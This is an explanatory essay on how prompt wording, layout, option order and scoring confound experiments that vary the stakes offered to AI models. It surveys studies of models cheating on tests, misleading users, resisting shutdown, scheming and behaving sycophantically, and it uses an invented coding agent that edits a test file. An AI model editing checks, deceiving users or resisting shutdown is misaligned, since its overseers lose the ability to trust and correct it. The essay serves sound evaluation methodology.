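# Prompt wording as a noise floor in experiments that vary an AI system's incentives

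## What an incentive-variation experiment tests and how wording can mislead it

In an incentive-variation experiment, researchers change what they tell an AI model about the gains and losses at stake, then measure whether its behaviour changes. The models are large language models, which respond to a written instruction (the prompt) with text or, when they work as agents, with actions such as editing files and sending emails. Researchers usually look for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or misleading a user. They state higher or lower stakes in the prompt, run the model many times at each setting, and count how often it misbehaves.

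### Why researchers vary the stakes

Counting how often an AI system misbehaves under a single incentive setting does not show why it misbehaves. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent could delete the same files because it is pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, because it misunderstood the request, or because it failed to recall it.

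Varying the incentives can help show whether a failure serves a goal. If it does, it should become more or less frequent as its payoff changes, whereas an ordinary malfunction should be just as frequent as before. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this reasoning by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices for profit is an agent, because it would change them if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

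Their worked example is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, moving in the direction it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slipping the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, so going right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%. If the odds on the cheese's location are reversed, these percentages swap. Before the change, nobody could tell a mouse that wants the cheese from one that turns right out of habit. Afterwards, the mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left once it knows about the change, while the other will keep turning right.

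By the same logic, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Propensity Inference* for measuring changes in a model's behaviour over measuring its level. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a scenario researchers built to bring out resistance. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so carefully tuned that a similar one could have produced almost any behaviour. Adding and removing the threat to the model, with everything else fixed, helps to separate these explanations. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise research that describes AI failures in human terms, but they too accept behaviour that tracks an objective "across counterfactual incentives" as support for a claim about why a model misbehaves, so long as the researchers also test simpler explanations.

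*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) builds this contrast into a set of agent tasks, each of which offers a shortcut. In two versions of each task the rules permit the shortcut, but it helps the agent finish in only one of them. If agents take the shortcut at different rates in these two versions, that is evidence that its usefulness affects their choice. Finding no difference supports a weaker inference, because a model may be pursuing a goal for which the offered benefit is irrelevant.

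Researchers can create an incentive in two ways. A *binding incentive* is part of the task's payoff rules. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) used one in a bargaining game, where the rules subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 from the result of a player who misstated their valuation. A *verbal incentive* appears only in the prompt and doesn't change the payoff rules. The paper's email-sorting task used one in a sentence about the metric that defines the agent's performance.

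### The basic terms

Take a short prompt for a coding agent:

> Fix the function so that all the tests pass. Do not edit the test file. If the tests pass, the team saves $100.

Misbehaviour here means editing the test file. The $100 is a *stakes level*, one of the experiment's ordered amounts or severities of incentive. Another could be $10,000. A *wording variant* changes the phrasing, layout or order of any options but keeps the meaning. "The team saves $100 if every test passes. Repair the function and leave the test file alone" is a second variant at the same stakes level.

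A *run* is one sampled response to a fixed prompt, or one complete episode if the model works as an agent. A *cell* is all the runs that share a model, a stakes level and a wording variant. An experiment with one model, three stakes levels and five wording variants at each level has fifteen cells.

The *slope* is the average change in the rate of misbehaviour per step up in stakes. A *dose-response* is a pattern in which the effect rises or falls as the cause increases. It is monotonic if it never reverses direction.

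Two kinds of noise make the slope harder to estimate. *Sampling noise* arises because language models normally pick their words partly at random, so two batches of runs from the same prompt will rarely contain the same number of failures. *Wording noise* is variation in the underlying failure rate, the rate an endless series of runs would settle on, between wording variants at the same stakes level. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, explains a similar distinction that psychologists draw when they assess a questionnaire. Test-retest reliability is how stable scores are when the same questions are asked again, and parallel-forms reliability is how stable they are when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning.

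More runs reduce sampling noise but not the uncertainty that comes from wording. Another thousand runs with the same sentence measure the AI's behavior under that sentence more precisely, but they don't show how it would have behaved under a paraphrase. The *noise floor* is the uncertainty about the stakes effect that remains because of wording, no matter how many runs each cell has.

### Every change of stakes is a change of prompt

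After training, a language model usually learns of a new payoff by reading about it, rather than by repeated trials, as a mouse learns where the cheese is. Even a binding incentive, such as a penalty in the scoring rules, can affect a single run only if the model has a description of it. An experimenter therefore cannot change the stakes without changing the prompt.

Changing as little text as possible limits wording effects, but even a single number can carry information about what the prompt leaves out. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), an early study of small prompt changes, ended its prompts with "I'm going to tip $1 for a perfect response!" and changed only the amount, to $10, $100 and $1,000. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warned that editing a prompt to change one factor may inadvertently change others.

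Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this problem with a model playing a grocery shopper. They offered it 40 products, each at eleven prices from zero to twice the regular price, and varied nothing else in the prompt. When they had the model fill in missing details, a higher current price led it to give higher figures for both the price the shopper had last paid and the price of the competing product. The simulated demand curve was implausible, with purchases first rising with price and then falling, whereas about a thousand human respondents bought less as prices rose. A tip of $1,000 could have similar side effects, since it may suggest a harder task or a richer client than a tip of $1.

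### An invented example

Most stakes experiments change far more than a number. The invented experiment below uses simple figures. It has three stakes levels, with one wording and 200 runs for each. It keeps the coding prompt above and changes only the last part.

| Stakes level | Text about the stakes | Runs with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | If the tests pass, the team saves $100. | 14% |
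| Medium | If the tests pass, the team saves $10,000 and keeps an important customer. | 20% |
| High | (In a new paragraph) This release matters more than anything else this year, and the tests must pass at all costs. If they do, the company saves $1,000,000 and keeps its most important customer. | 26% |

The model's cheating rate rises with each increase in the money at stake, with a slope of 6 percentage points per step. The larger sums may be causing the rise, but a loaded phrase in the highest-stakes prompt, the length or layout of the prompts, or chance could also have produced it. Repeating the experiment with reworded prompts would help test these explanations.

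If the model responds to the payoff, the rise should reappear when the prompts are reworded. New sentences about $100, $10,000 and $1,000,000 might raise or lower all three rates together, but the rate should still increase from level to level by a similar amount. Changes to the text that don't alter the payoff should have little effect. *Resist and Update* (2026) reports a similar contrast in two small models. Pressure that should not have affected the answer flipped it at a rate of 0.77 in the larger model and 0.91 in the smaller, while matched changes of style and prestige flipped it at a rate of 0.00. This is evidence against the idea that any change of context would have changed the models' answers, but it doesn't by itself show whether they responded to the pressure or to the particular phrases that expressed it.

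Those phrases can affect a model's behaviour considerably. "At all costs" is close to an instruction, and it competes with the rule against editing the test file. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) for missing control conditions and null hypotheses. It cites Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic while its trainer unknowingly cued it when to respond. A loaded phrase may cue a model in a similar way. Järviniemi and colleagues found that changing whether misbehaviour would achieve its intended outcome had only small effects across 23 models. They take this as some evidence that models follow the "narratively salient" parts of a scenario more than the consequences of their actions, though they add that their threats and conflicts often filled several paragraphs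 and their changes to consequences were subtler.

On this account, removing "at all costs" from the million-dollar prompt should bring the top rate back towards 20%, and adding the phrase to the $100 prompt should raise the bottom rate. The phrase cannot explain the rise from 14% to 20%, because neither of those prompts contains it.

Length could explain both steps, since each prompt is longer than the one below it. In the same experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, adding irrelevant content made misbehaviour more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, with almost no effect in Google's and mixed results in OpenAI's. An experimenter who tested only one developer's models could mistake such an effect for a response to stakes, whether the rate rose or fell. If length or layout is the cause, the rate should not change with the stakes in new prompts of equal length and identical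 layout, and adding neutral text to the $100 prompt should change its rate.

Position in the conversation also matters. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire about choosing a smaller sum now or a larger one later, and calculated how steeply each model discounted the future. A sentence telling the model that it was under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when the sentence followed a first round of answers. This is a *wording-by-stakes interaction*, in which the effect of stakes differs from one wording variant to another.

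The remaining explanation for the rise is chance. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared prompts with and without a monetary incentive across 23 models and found average accuracy of 68.6% with the incentive and 68.1% without. Individual pairings of a model and a task showed differences, but most were within 10 percentage points in either direction, which is at most two correct answers out of 20 trials. The gains and losses were spread about evenly around zero. Anyone who had run only one of the favourable pairings could have reported that money improves performance. The invented example has 200 runs per level, so chance affects its results less, though how much less would have to be calculated. If chance produced the rise, new runs should show no consistent rise, even with the same prompts.

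Luck can also enter through the choice of prompt, and rerunning the same prompts will not expose it. Järviniemi and colleagues describe researchers who see no misbehaviour in a scenario with a threat, rework the scenario until some appears, and only then write a version without the threat. Because only the threatening version was selected for producing misbehaviour, the second version would probably show less of it whatever the researchers had changed. In the invented example, a high-stakes prompt that had been reworked until it produced cheating would still show a 26% rate on every repeat, but new wordings would bring the rate down.

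Rewording a prompt is a weaker test than it looks if the new wording has the same fault as the old. Paraphrasing "at all costs" as "whatever it takes" keeps the cue, and faithful paraphrases of a long prompt tend to be long. New prompts have to be deliberately written so that phrasing and length no longer change along with the stakes. More than one explanation can also be true. A model may respond slightly to the money and strongly to the phrase, in which case the rise will still appear under new wording but will be smaller. If the rise vanishes or reverses under some wordings, it is a *brittle response*. Until someone has tried those other wordings, the result supports only the restricted kind of claim that Lin describes, which holds "under this exact wording".

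## How much behaviour changes when only the wording changes

Most research on wording uses benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers. Rewording a benchmark question leaves its correct answer unchanged, so a shift in the score is easy to interpret. Cheating, deception and other misbehaviour have no answer key, and fewer researchers have measured how wording affects them. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the wording changes, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

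### Layout and separators

The most widely quoted figure is a gap of 76 percentage points in accuracy between two layouts of the same task. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only features such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage:". They tried ten random layouts of each of 53 tasks and calculated the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best layout and the worst. The 76-point spread was an extreme case, from LLaMA-2-13B. The median spread was 7.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they tested on 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

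Those models are long out of date, but somewhat newer ones reacted just as strongly to an even smaller change. The prompts in many benchmarks include a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A Llama model almost nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B was no less sensitive to the separator. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?".

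A spread reflects only the two most extreme variants, so it tends to grow as researchers try more variants. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the 30 separators, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would fall below 6 points. An experimenter who picks five ordinary layouts will therefore usually see much less variation than the headline figures suggest, with a small risk that one layout gives a very different result from the rest.

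### Typos, padding and paraphrase

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of prompt change on the same six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered individual words by adding typos, inserting spaces, splitting or merging words, and deleting common ones. They padded prompts with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. They also added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement, and used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions in three ways. They used GPT-5 to check whether the riskiest word-level changes preserved the meaning, and it flagged five of 2,400 altered questions as having lost information needed for the answer.

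The table gives their results for two commercial models. Each change is the drop in average accuracy, in percentage points, under the variant of its kind that lowered accuracy most.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Altered words | −6.5 | −9.3 |
| Padding | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Added persona, emotion or restatement | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Paraphrase | −0.4 | −5.7 |

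The largest losses came from damage that no careful experimenter would allow into a prompt, such as a 50% chance of a typo in each word. Some of these losses occurred because models on a coding benchmark copied split words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. The word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B's score on that benchmark from 47.6% to 1.8%. Padding had little effect on the two commercial models, but quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6.

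Paraphrases are closer to the wording variants in an incentive-variation experiment, and the two commercial models responded to them differently. Claude's average score stayed within half a point of the original under all three kinds of paraphrase, while GPT-5's fell by 4.6 to 5.7 points. The GPT-5 estimate is imprecise. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for its largest loss was 0.7 to 12.4 points. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its scores may vary less in normal use. But reasoning is unlikely to remove the problem entirely, since letting Claude reason step by step only reduced its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

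GPT-5's scores under the three kinds of paraphrase were within about a point of one another, and all were well below its score on the original questions. An experimenter who compared only the paraphrases would have concluded that wording hardly mattered. So if an experimenter writes the low-stakes prompt by hand and has a model rewrite the high-stakes one, the rewriting alone could make the results differ.

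The emotional phrases are the closest thing in this study to a statement of stakes. Adding one lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 4.1 points, adding a persona lowered it by 4.0 points, and paraphrasing the question lowered it by more. The emotional content may therefore have contributed nothing to the 4.1-point drop, though without the other two results the drop would look like a response to emotional pressure.

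There is less evidence on models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which both date from 2025, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *DecoyCount* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on counting objects in images and changed "are there" to "are visible" in the questions. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 39.6%, as 246 wrong answers became right and 135 right answers became wrong. It rose by 19.8 points on one type of question and fell by 6.2 on another. "Visible" also makes the question clearer, so the effect is not purely due to wording. Rewordings often add information in this way. *AlienBench* (2026), which has models describe an alien creature, uses five paraphrases of its prompt, and one of them adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet.

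### Variation between questions and variation between prompts

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They gave every answer a score Y of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

> Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here D is the question and P is the version of the prompt. The first part, item difficulty, is large when a model gets some questions right under nearly every version and others wrong under nearly every version. The second part, prompt sensitivity, is large when a model gets the same question right under one version and wrong under another. Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

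An invented case with three questions and four wordings shows how this works.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | right |

The total variance is 0.222, of which 0.056 lies between questions and 0.167 within them, so the brittleness score is 75%. Yet the model gets two of the three questions right under every wording, so its accuracy never changes. A model can therefore have a high brittleness score and a stable average.

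In the real data, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate wording noise from sampling noise, so they describe the prompt share as an upper bound.

They also found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes Claude and GPT-5 and counts any change of order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Padding the prompts with line breaks or quotation marks changed the rankings most.

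Other researchers have seen individual answers change while the average barely changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a test of social bias in which a model can decline to answer by choosing "unknown". Keeping the options in one fixed order misstated the overall rate of declining by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between an answer and "unknown" when the order changed. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

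Many incentive-variation experiments use only a few scenarios. In a benchmark with a thousand questions, shifts in individual answers can cancel out, but an experiment built on a single coding task, such as the invented one above, has no other scenarios to offset a shift. Stable benchmark averages are therefore weak evidence that the rate of misbehaviour in one scenario will be stable.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

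Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring methods. Many evaluations pick the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. Others search the response for a fixed pattern and count a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong. A new wording can change the form of an answer without changing its content, and these methods will record this as a change in accuracy.

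Researchers gave seven models 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and compared conventional scoring with scoring by another model, which checked each written response against the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates under conventional scoring and half a point with the model as judge. Among four open-weight models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge. For mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions also gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

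Later work supports the claim that scoring matters. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 questions under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. The models averaged about 75% in the default set-up. On average, only 60% of answers stayed correct under every option order, 40% under every prompt format, and 31% under both scoring methods. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89% on the same questions. Scoring mattered most, but option order and prompt format also had large effects.

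*Flaw or Artifact?* and *Brittlebench* conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different changes. Hua and colleagues rewrote the instructions and the answer format in fluent English but did not change the question. Romanou and colleagues also damaged the text of the question, and most of the large losses they found came from that damage. When they only paraphrased the questions, every model except GPT-5 lost about a point or less, which is close to what Hua and colleagues would predict.

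The conflict is real for GPT-5, which lost up to 5.7 points under paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues let the models write freely and read the chosen letter from a marked field, so a comparison of probabilities cannot explain the loss. They could still have missed answers written outside that field. Having a model judge the same responses would help settle the question, but Hua and colleagues did not test GPT-5.

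Their own check with human graders is also evidence against dismissing wording effects. The graders marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. As in the invented case above, individual answers can change a good deal while the average barely moves.

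A judge model is also harder to trust when there is no answer key. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* only had to compare a response with a known answer, whereas a judge of misbehaviour has to decide whether an agent misled its user or went beyond its instructions. That decision can depend on how the judge's prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts and found no feature of phrasing that consistently made different judge models agree more. Where possible, experimenters should rely on direct evidence, such as whether the test file changed.

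### Option order and questions of opinion

Many experiments make a model choose between listed actions, and the order of the list can determine the choice. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), for example, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked what kind of energy a radiator gives off. It chose option A in all four orderings tested, whether A was "heat", "electrical", "solar" or "light", so it was right only when A was "heat".

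Wording affects a model's answers more when a question has no correct answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about political views and values, using models from four open-weight families. They set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness in the models' output. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

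| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels (such as numbers for letters) | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Substituting synonyms made almost no difference to the answers to either kind of question, while reordering the options changed answers to both. If four options rotated through every position, a model that always chose the first one would score 0.25, and the scores on the opinion questions were close to that. An experimenter who varies only the phrasing of a multiple-choice scenario could miss the largest source of wording noise. Kamal and colleagues forced models to choose from a list, so their figures may not apply to open-ended responses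 or to agents.

The order of options can also affect high-stakes decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested a GPT model and a Claude model on crisis scenarios, shuffling the options in every run. In arms control scenarios with two options, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time and Claude 54.7%. Moving an option from first to second place thus raised its share by about 24 percentage points for GPT and 9 for Claude. In another set of two-option scenarios, neither model showed a preference for either position. Shuffling gave every option an equal chance of appearing in each position, so position could not favour one policy over another.

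Even the direction of an order effect can depend on how a question is asked. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, found mostly small order effects, but GPT-5-mini was an exception. It favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it had to restate its answer freely and the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no, so no single correction for position would work for both formats.

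### Refusals, honesty and sycophancy

Part of the difference between two wordings may be sampling noise. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this noise in refusals, using 876 harmful requests and four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Larsen ran each request 20 times on each model, varying only the temperature and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests produced more than one kind of response, such as a refusal in one run and full or partial help in another. A single run matched the most common response 92.4% of the time, and three runs raised this to 95%.

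At temperature zero, 9.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B still produced different responses, compared with 19.6% at a temperature of 1. This noise is a problem for studies that, like Kamal and colleagues', run each prompt once at temperature zero and attribute every difference to wording.

To identify a wording effect, researchers have to compare scores from reworded prompts with scores from repeats of the same prompt. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team did this for 14 models on three evaluations, covering honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy. The team had a model write 26 variations of each starting prompt, then compared the changes in score with the changes between repeats of the original. For sycophancy, the variations changed the scores of almost all the models by more than repetition did. The pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion.

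Beyond that, the results were inconsistent. A variation that made one model look worse often made no difference to another or made it look better, and more capable models were not consistently less affected. Presenting the request as hypothetical did consistently increase sycophancy, especially in weaker models, but that arguably changes the meaning as well as the wording. The project was also small, with two starting prompts each for honesty and persuasion, three for sycophancy, and 20 runs of each original but only four of each variation. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the rate observed in four runs will typically be off by 25 percentage points by chance. The project is therefore better evidence that wording can affect these behaviours than of how large the effect is.

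Careful paraphrasing sometimes has no detectable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models attend first to a living subject or to an object, and found no reliable shift in four models across 262 reworded scenarios. Each new version had to keep the numbers, the setting and the order of the options, and two judge models had to approve it. The result suggests that paraphrasing can have very little effect when everything else stays fixed, but it does not cover looser rewording.

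*AfriSyCo* (2026) measured something close to a wording-by-stakes interaction, using questions about African-language content and varying how assertively a claim was stated instead of the stakes. Assertive framing pushed models towards the targeted answer under all three wordings, but by 42.5 points under one, 28.5 under another and 20.1 under the third. If stakes behave the same way, an experiment with one wording could get the direction of their effect right but its size wrong by a factor of two.

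In a further test, with prompts in the Ghanaian language Twi, a single paraphrase lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the targeted answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. *AfriSyCo* treats this as a failure to replicate and concludes that wording is part of what such an evaluation measures.

When the model works as an agent, wording can also influence its choice of actions. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that models remained sensitive to phrasing when they could use tools that returned intermediate results. A tool gives the same output for the same input however the prompt is worded, but the wording can affect whether the model calls the tool and what input it provides. An agent that can read files and run or edit tests makes many such decisions.

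### Why wording matters

There is no complete explanation, but several studies point to how models represent prompts. A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and transforms them layer by layer before predicting the next word. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared these states for prompts with the same meaning. If h is the hidden state and π is the probability of a given next word, then approximately

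> |Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ × ‖Δh‖

The left side is how much rewording changes the log probability of the word. The first term on the right is how strongly that log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the hidden states of the two prompts. Liu and Chu found that in Llama-3.2-3B this distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the model brought prompts with the same meaning together, the distance would shrink towards zero and the outputs would have to match.

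The inequality only sets an upper bound, and a high bound allows a large difference without requiring one. Their intervention is stronger evidence, because sensitivity fell consistently when they forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer. They worked with models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the explanation may not apply unchanged to much larger ones.

Training may contribute to the problem. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each task and compared how each phrasing would adjust the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. A training method that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variability on individual examples in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy. On layout, Su and colleagues found that the better separators directed the model's attention to the relevant parts of the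 examples. Stating in the prompt which separator it used raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points, so part of the problem was probably that the model failed to identify where one example ended and the next began.

For questions of opinion, where no answer is correct, Kamal and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a model may treat the wording or the order of the options as evidence about how it should respond. This would be a reasonable use of the prompt rather than a malfunction. The simulated shopper in Gui and Toubia's experiment did something similar when it inferred past prices from the current one.

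Wording probably matters most when a model is close to undecided. In Larsen's study, the least stable requests mostly concerned copyrighted text, where the models wavered between refusing, helping partly and helping fully. If a rewording multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by 1.65, a rate of 50% would rise to 62%, but a rate of 2% would rise only to 3.3%. A model that almost never misbehaves will therefore look robust to wording even if the rewording changes its odds just as much. Tuning a scenario until a model misbehaves about half the time leaves room for stakes to raise or lower the rate, but it also leaves the most room for wording to do so.

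## Changing the stakes without changing anything else in the prompt

An experimenter can remove most wording differences between stakes levels by building every prompt from one template, with a single slot that a script fills with the amount at stake. The text outside the slot is then identical at every level, so a loaded phrase or an extra paragraph there cannot raise the rate at only one level. The text inside the slot must still differ, so the experiment also needs control conditions.

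### Writing the template

The invented coding prompt needs only a small change:

> Fix the function so that all the tests pass. Do not edit the test file. If the tests pass, the team saves ${amount}.

Amounts of $200, $500 and $900 give three prompts of equal length, with the amount in the same place. The amounts in the original example, from $100 to $1,000,000, differed in their number of digits and commas as well as in size. Keeping the length equal narrows the range, since $900 is only four and a half times $200. Models read text in chunks called tokens, so the filled-in prompts should have the same number of tokens as well as characters.

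The contents of the slot should differ in only one respect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models write better when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. The prompts in each pair were identical except for the outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's text won a competition, but those outcomes could differ in several ways at once. In the animal set, one prompt might promise to save 60 humans and the other a single cockroach, which changes both the species and the number. That suited a study of each model's own preferences, but an experiment on the size of the stakes would have to keep the species fixed and vary the number.

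If the model chooses from a list, each order of the options should appear equally often at every stakes level. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) called the two moves in a game "Option A" and "Option B" and used no moral language. But Option A was always the uncooperative move, so any tendency to pick "A" would count as a lack of cooperation. Swapping the labels in half the runs at each level solves this, and with three or more options the experimenter can rotate them.

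The answer format should stay the same too. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models make five decisions in economic games, such as how much money to share with another player. Replacing a free choice of number with a list of 21 options significantly changed the results for 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. They recommend open answers where the task allows them, which also avoids having to balance the order of options.

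Finally, every stakes level should use the same tasks and run over the same period. Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. If the low-stakes runs all came before an update and the high-stakes runs after it, a change caused by the update could look like an effect of stakes.

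### Why zero needs separate treatment

Many experiments include a level with no incentive, which can be written in several ways. Zaman and colleagues label the lowest level "none" in all six of their tasks, but the label covers three kinds of prompt. In Bargaining, the rules describe a penalty of 0. In Sales and two other tasks, the prompt states that the model's performance is not tracked. In the remaining two, the prompt contains no incentive text at all.

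Deleting the incentive sentence from the coding prompt removes eight words and the prompt's only mentions of money and a team. Any of these changes could cause a difference between this prompt's results and those of the $200 version. Writing "the team saves $0" keeps the length almost the same, but the phrase is odd, and a model may interpret it as a joke or a hint. Gui and Toubia faced a similar problem when they offered their simulated shopper products at a price of zero, which is probably rare in training data. They checked that the demand curve kept its implausible shape when they excluded that price.

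The safest course is to run both the version with the incentive sentence deleted and the version that states an amount of zero, but to estimate the slope only from positive amounts, where the prompts differ only in the number. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of mentioning an incentive, and comparing the explicit zero with the lowest positive amount shows the effect of offering one.

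*Artificial Effort* similarly kept a bare prompt as a control, separate from the four conditions that varied whether the prompt offered pay and whether it asked for imitation of a human. Zhou and Ackerman used an intermediate version that kept the competition but mentioned no sponsor or outcome. This separates the effect of the outcome from the effect of competing.

### Two published sets of stakes levels

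Bargaining, by Zaman and colleagues, comes close to varying only the stakes in its prompt. Two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state, so an agent can get more by overstating its own. A fixed block of text explains the rules, including a penalty for misstatement, and a script inserts the expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250. Zaman and colleagues chose 80 so that lying would roughly break even in the most lopsided pairings, and 250 so that it would always leave the agent worse off.

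Even here, the levels differ in more than the amount. The numbers have one, two and three digits, and at the lowest level the prompt describes a penalty of zero. The steps are also unequal (80 and then 170), so an average change "per step" combines increases of different sizes. The word "penalty" appears at every level, so it may reduce lying overall but cannot by itself explain a difference between levels.

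A large penalty could also discourage lying by signalling disapproval, without the model weighing the penalty against the gain. The task can test this because it also varies how lopsided the valuations are. If payoffs are counted in tokens, an honest agent with a valuation of 1 gets about 33 tokens against an agent with a valuation of 2, so it can gain at most about 67 by lying. Against an agent with a valuation of 100, it gets about 1 token honestly and can gain up to 99 by lying. A penalty of 80 should therefore deter a model that weighs penalty against gain more in the first pairing than in the second, while a model that responds only to disapproval has no reason to treat the pairings differently.

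The Sales task is much harder to interpret. The model plays a seller who answers a buyer's questions about a product, and misbehaviour means giving false or misleading answers.

| Level | Text | Points per sale | Tracking | Goal | Priority of the goal | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Your performance is not tracked." | No mention | Ruled out | No mention | No mention | 5 words |
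| Moderate | "You earn 10 points per successful sale." | 10 | Implied | A sale | No mention | 7 words |
| High | "You earn 100 points per successful sale. This is your primary performance metric." | 100 | Explicit | A sale | Above other measures | 13 words |

Going from no stakes to moderate stakes adds a reward, but it also adds a goal and removes the assurance that nobody is keeping track. That assurance could reduce lying, because the seller has nothing to gain, or increase it, because nobody will find out. The next step multiplies the reward by ten and adds a sentence that ranks sales above any other measure of performance. For a seller who is also supposed to answer honestly, that sentence is close to an instruction to put sales before honesty.

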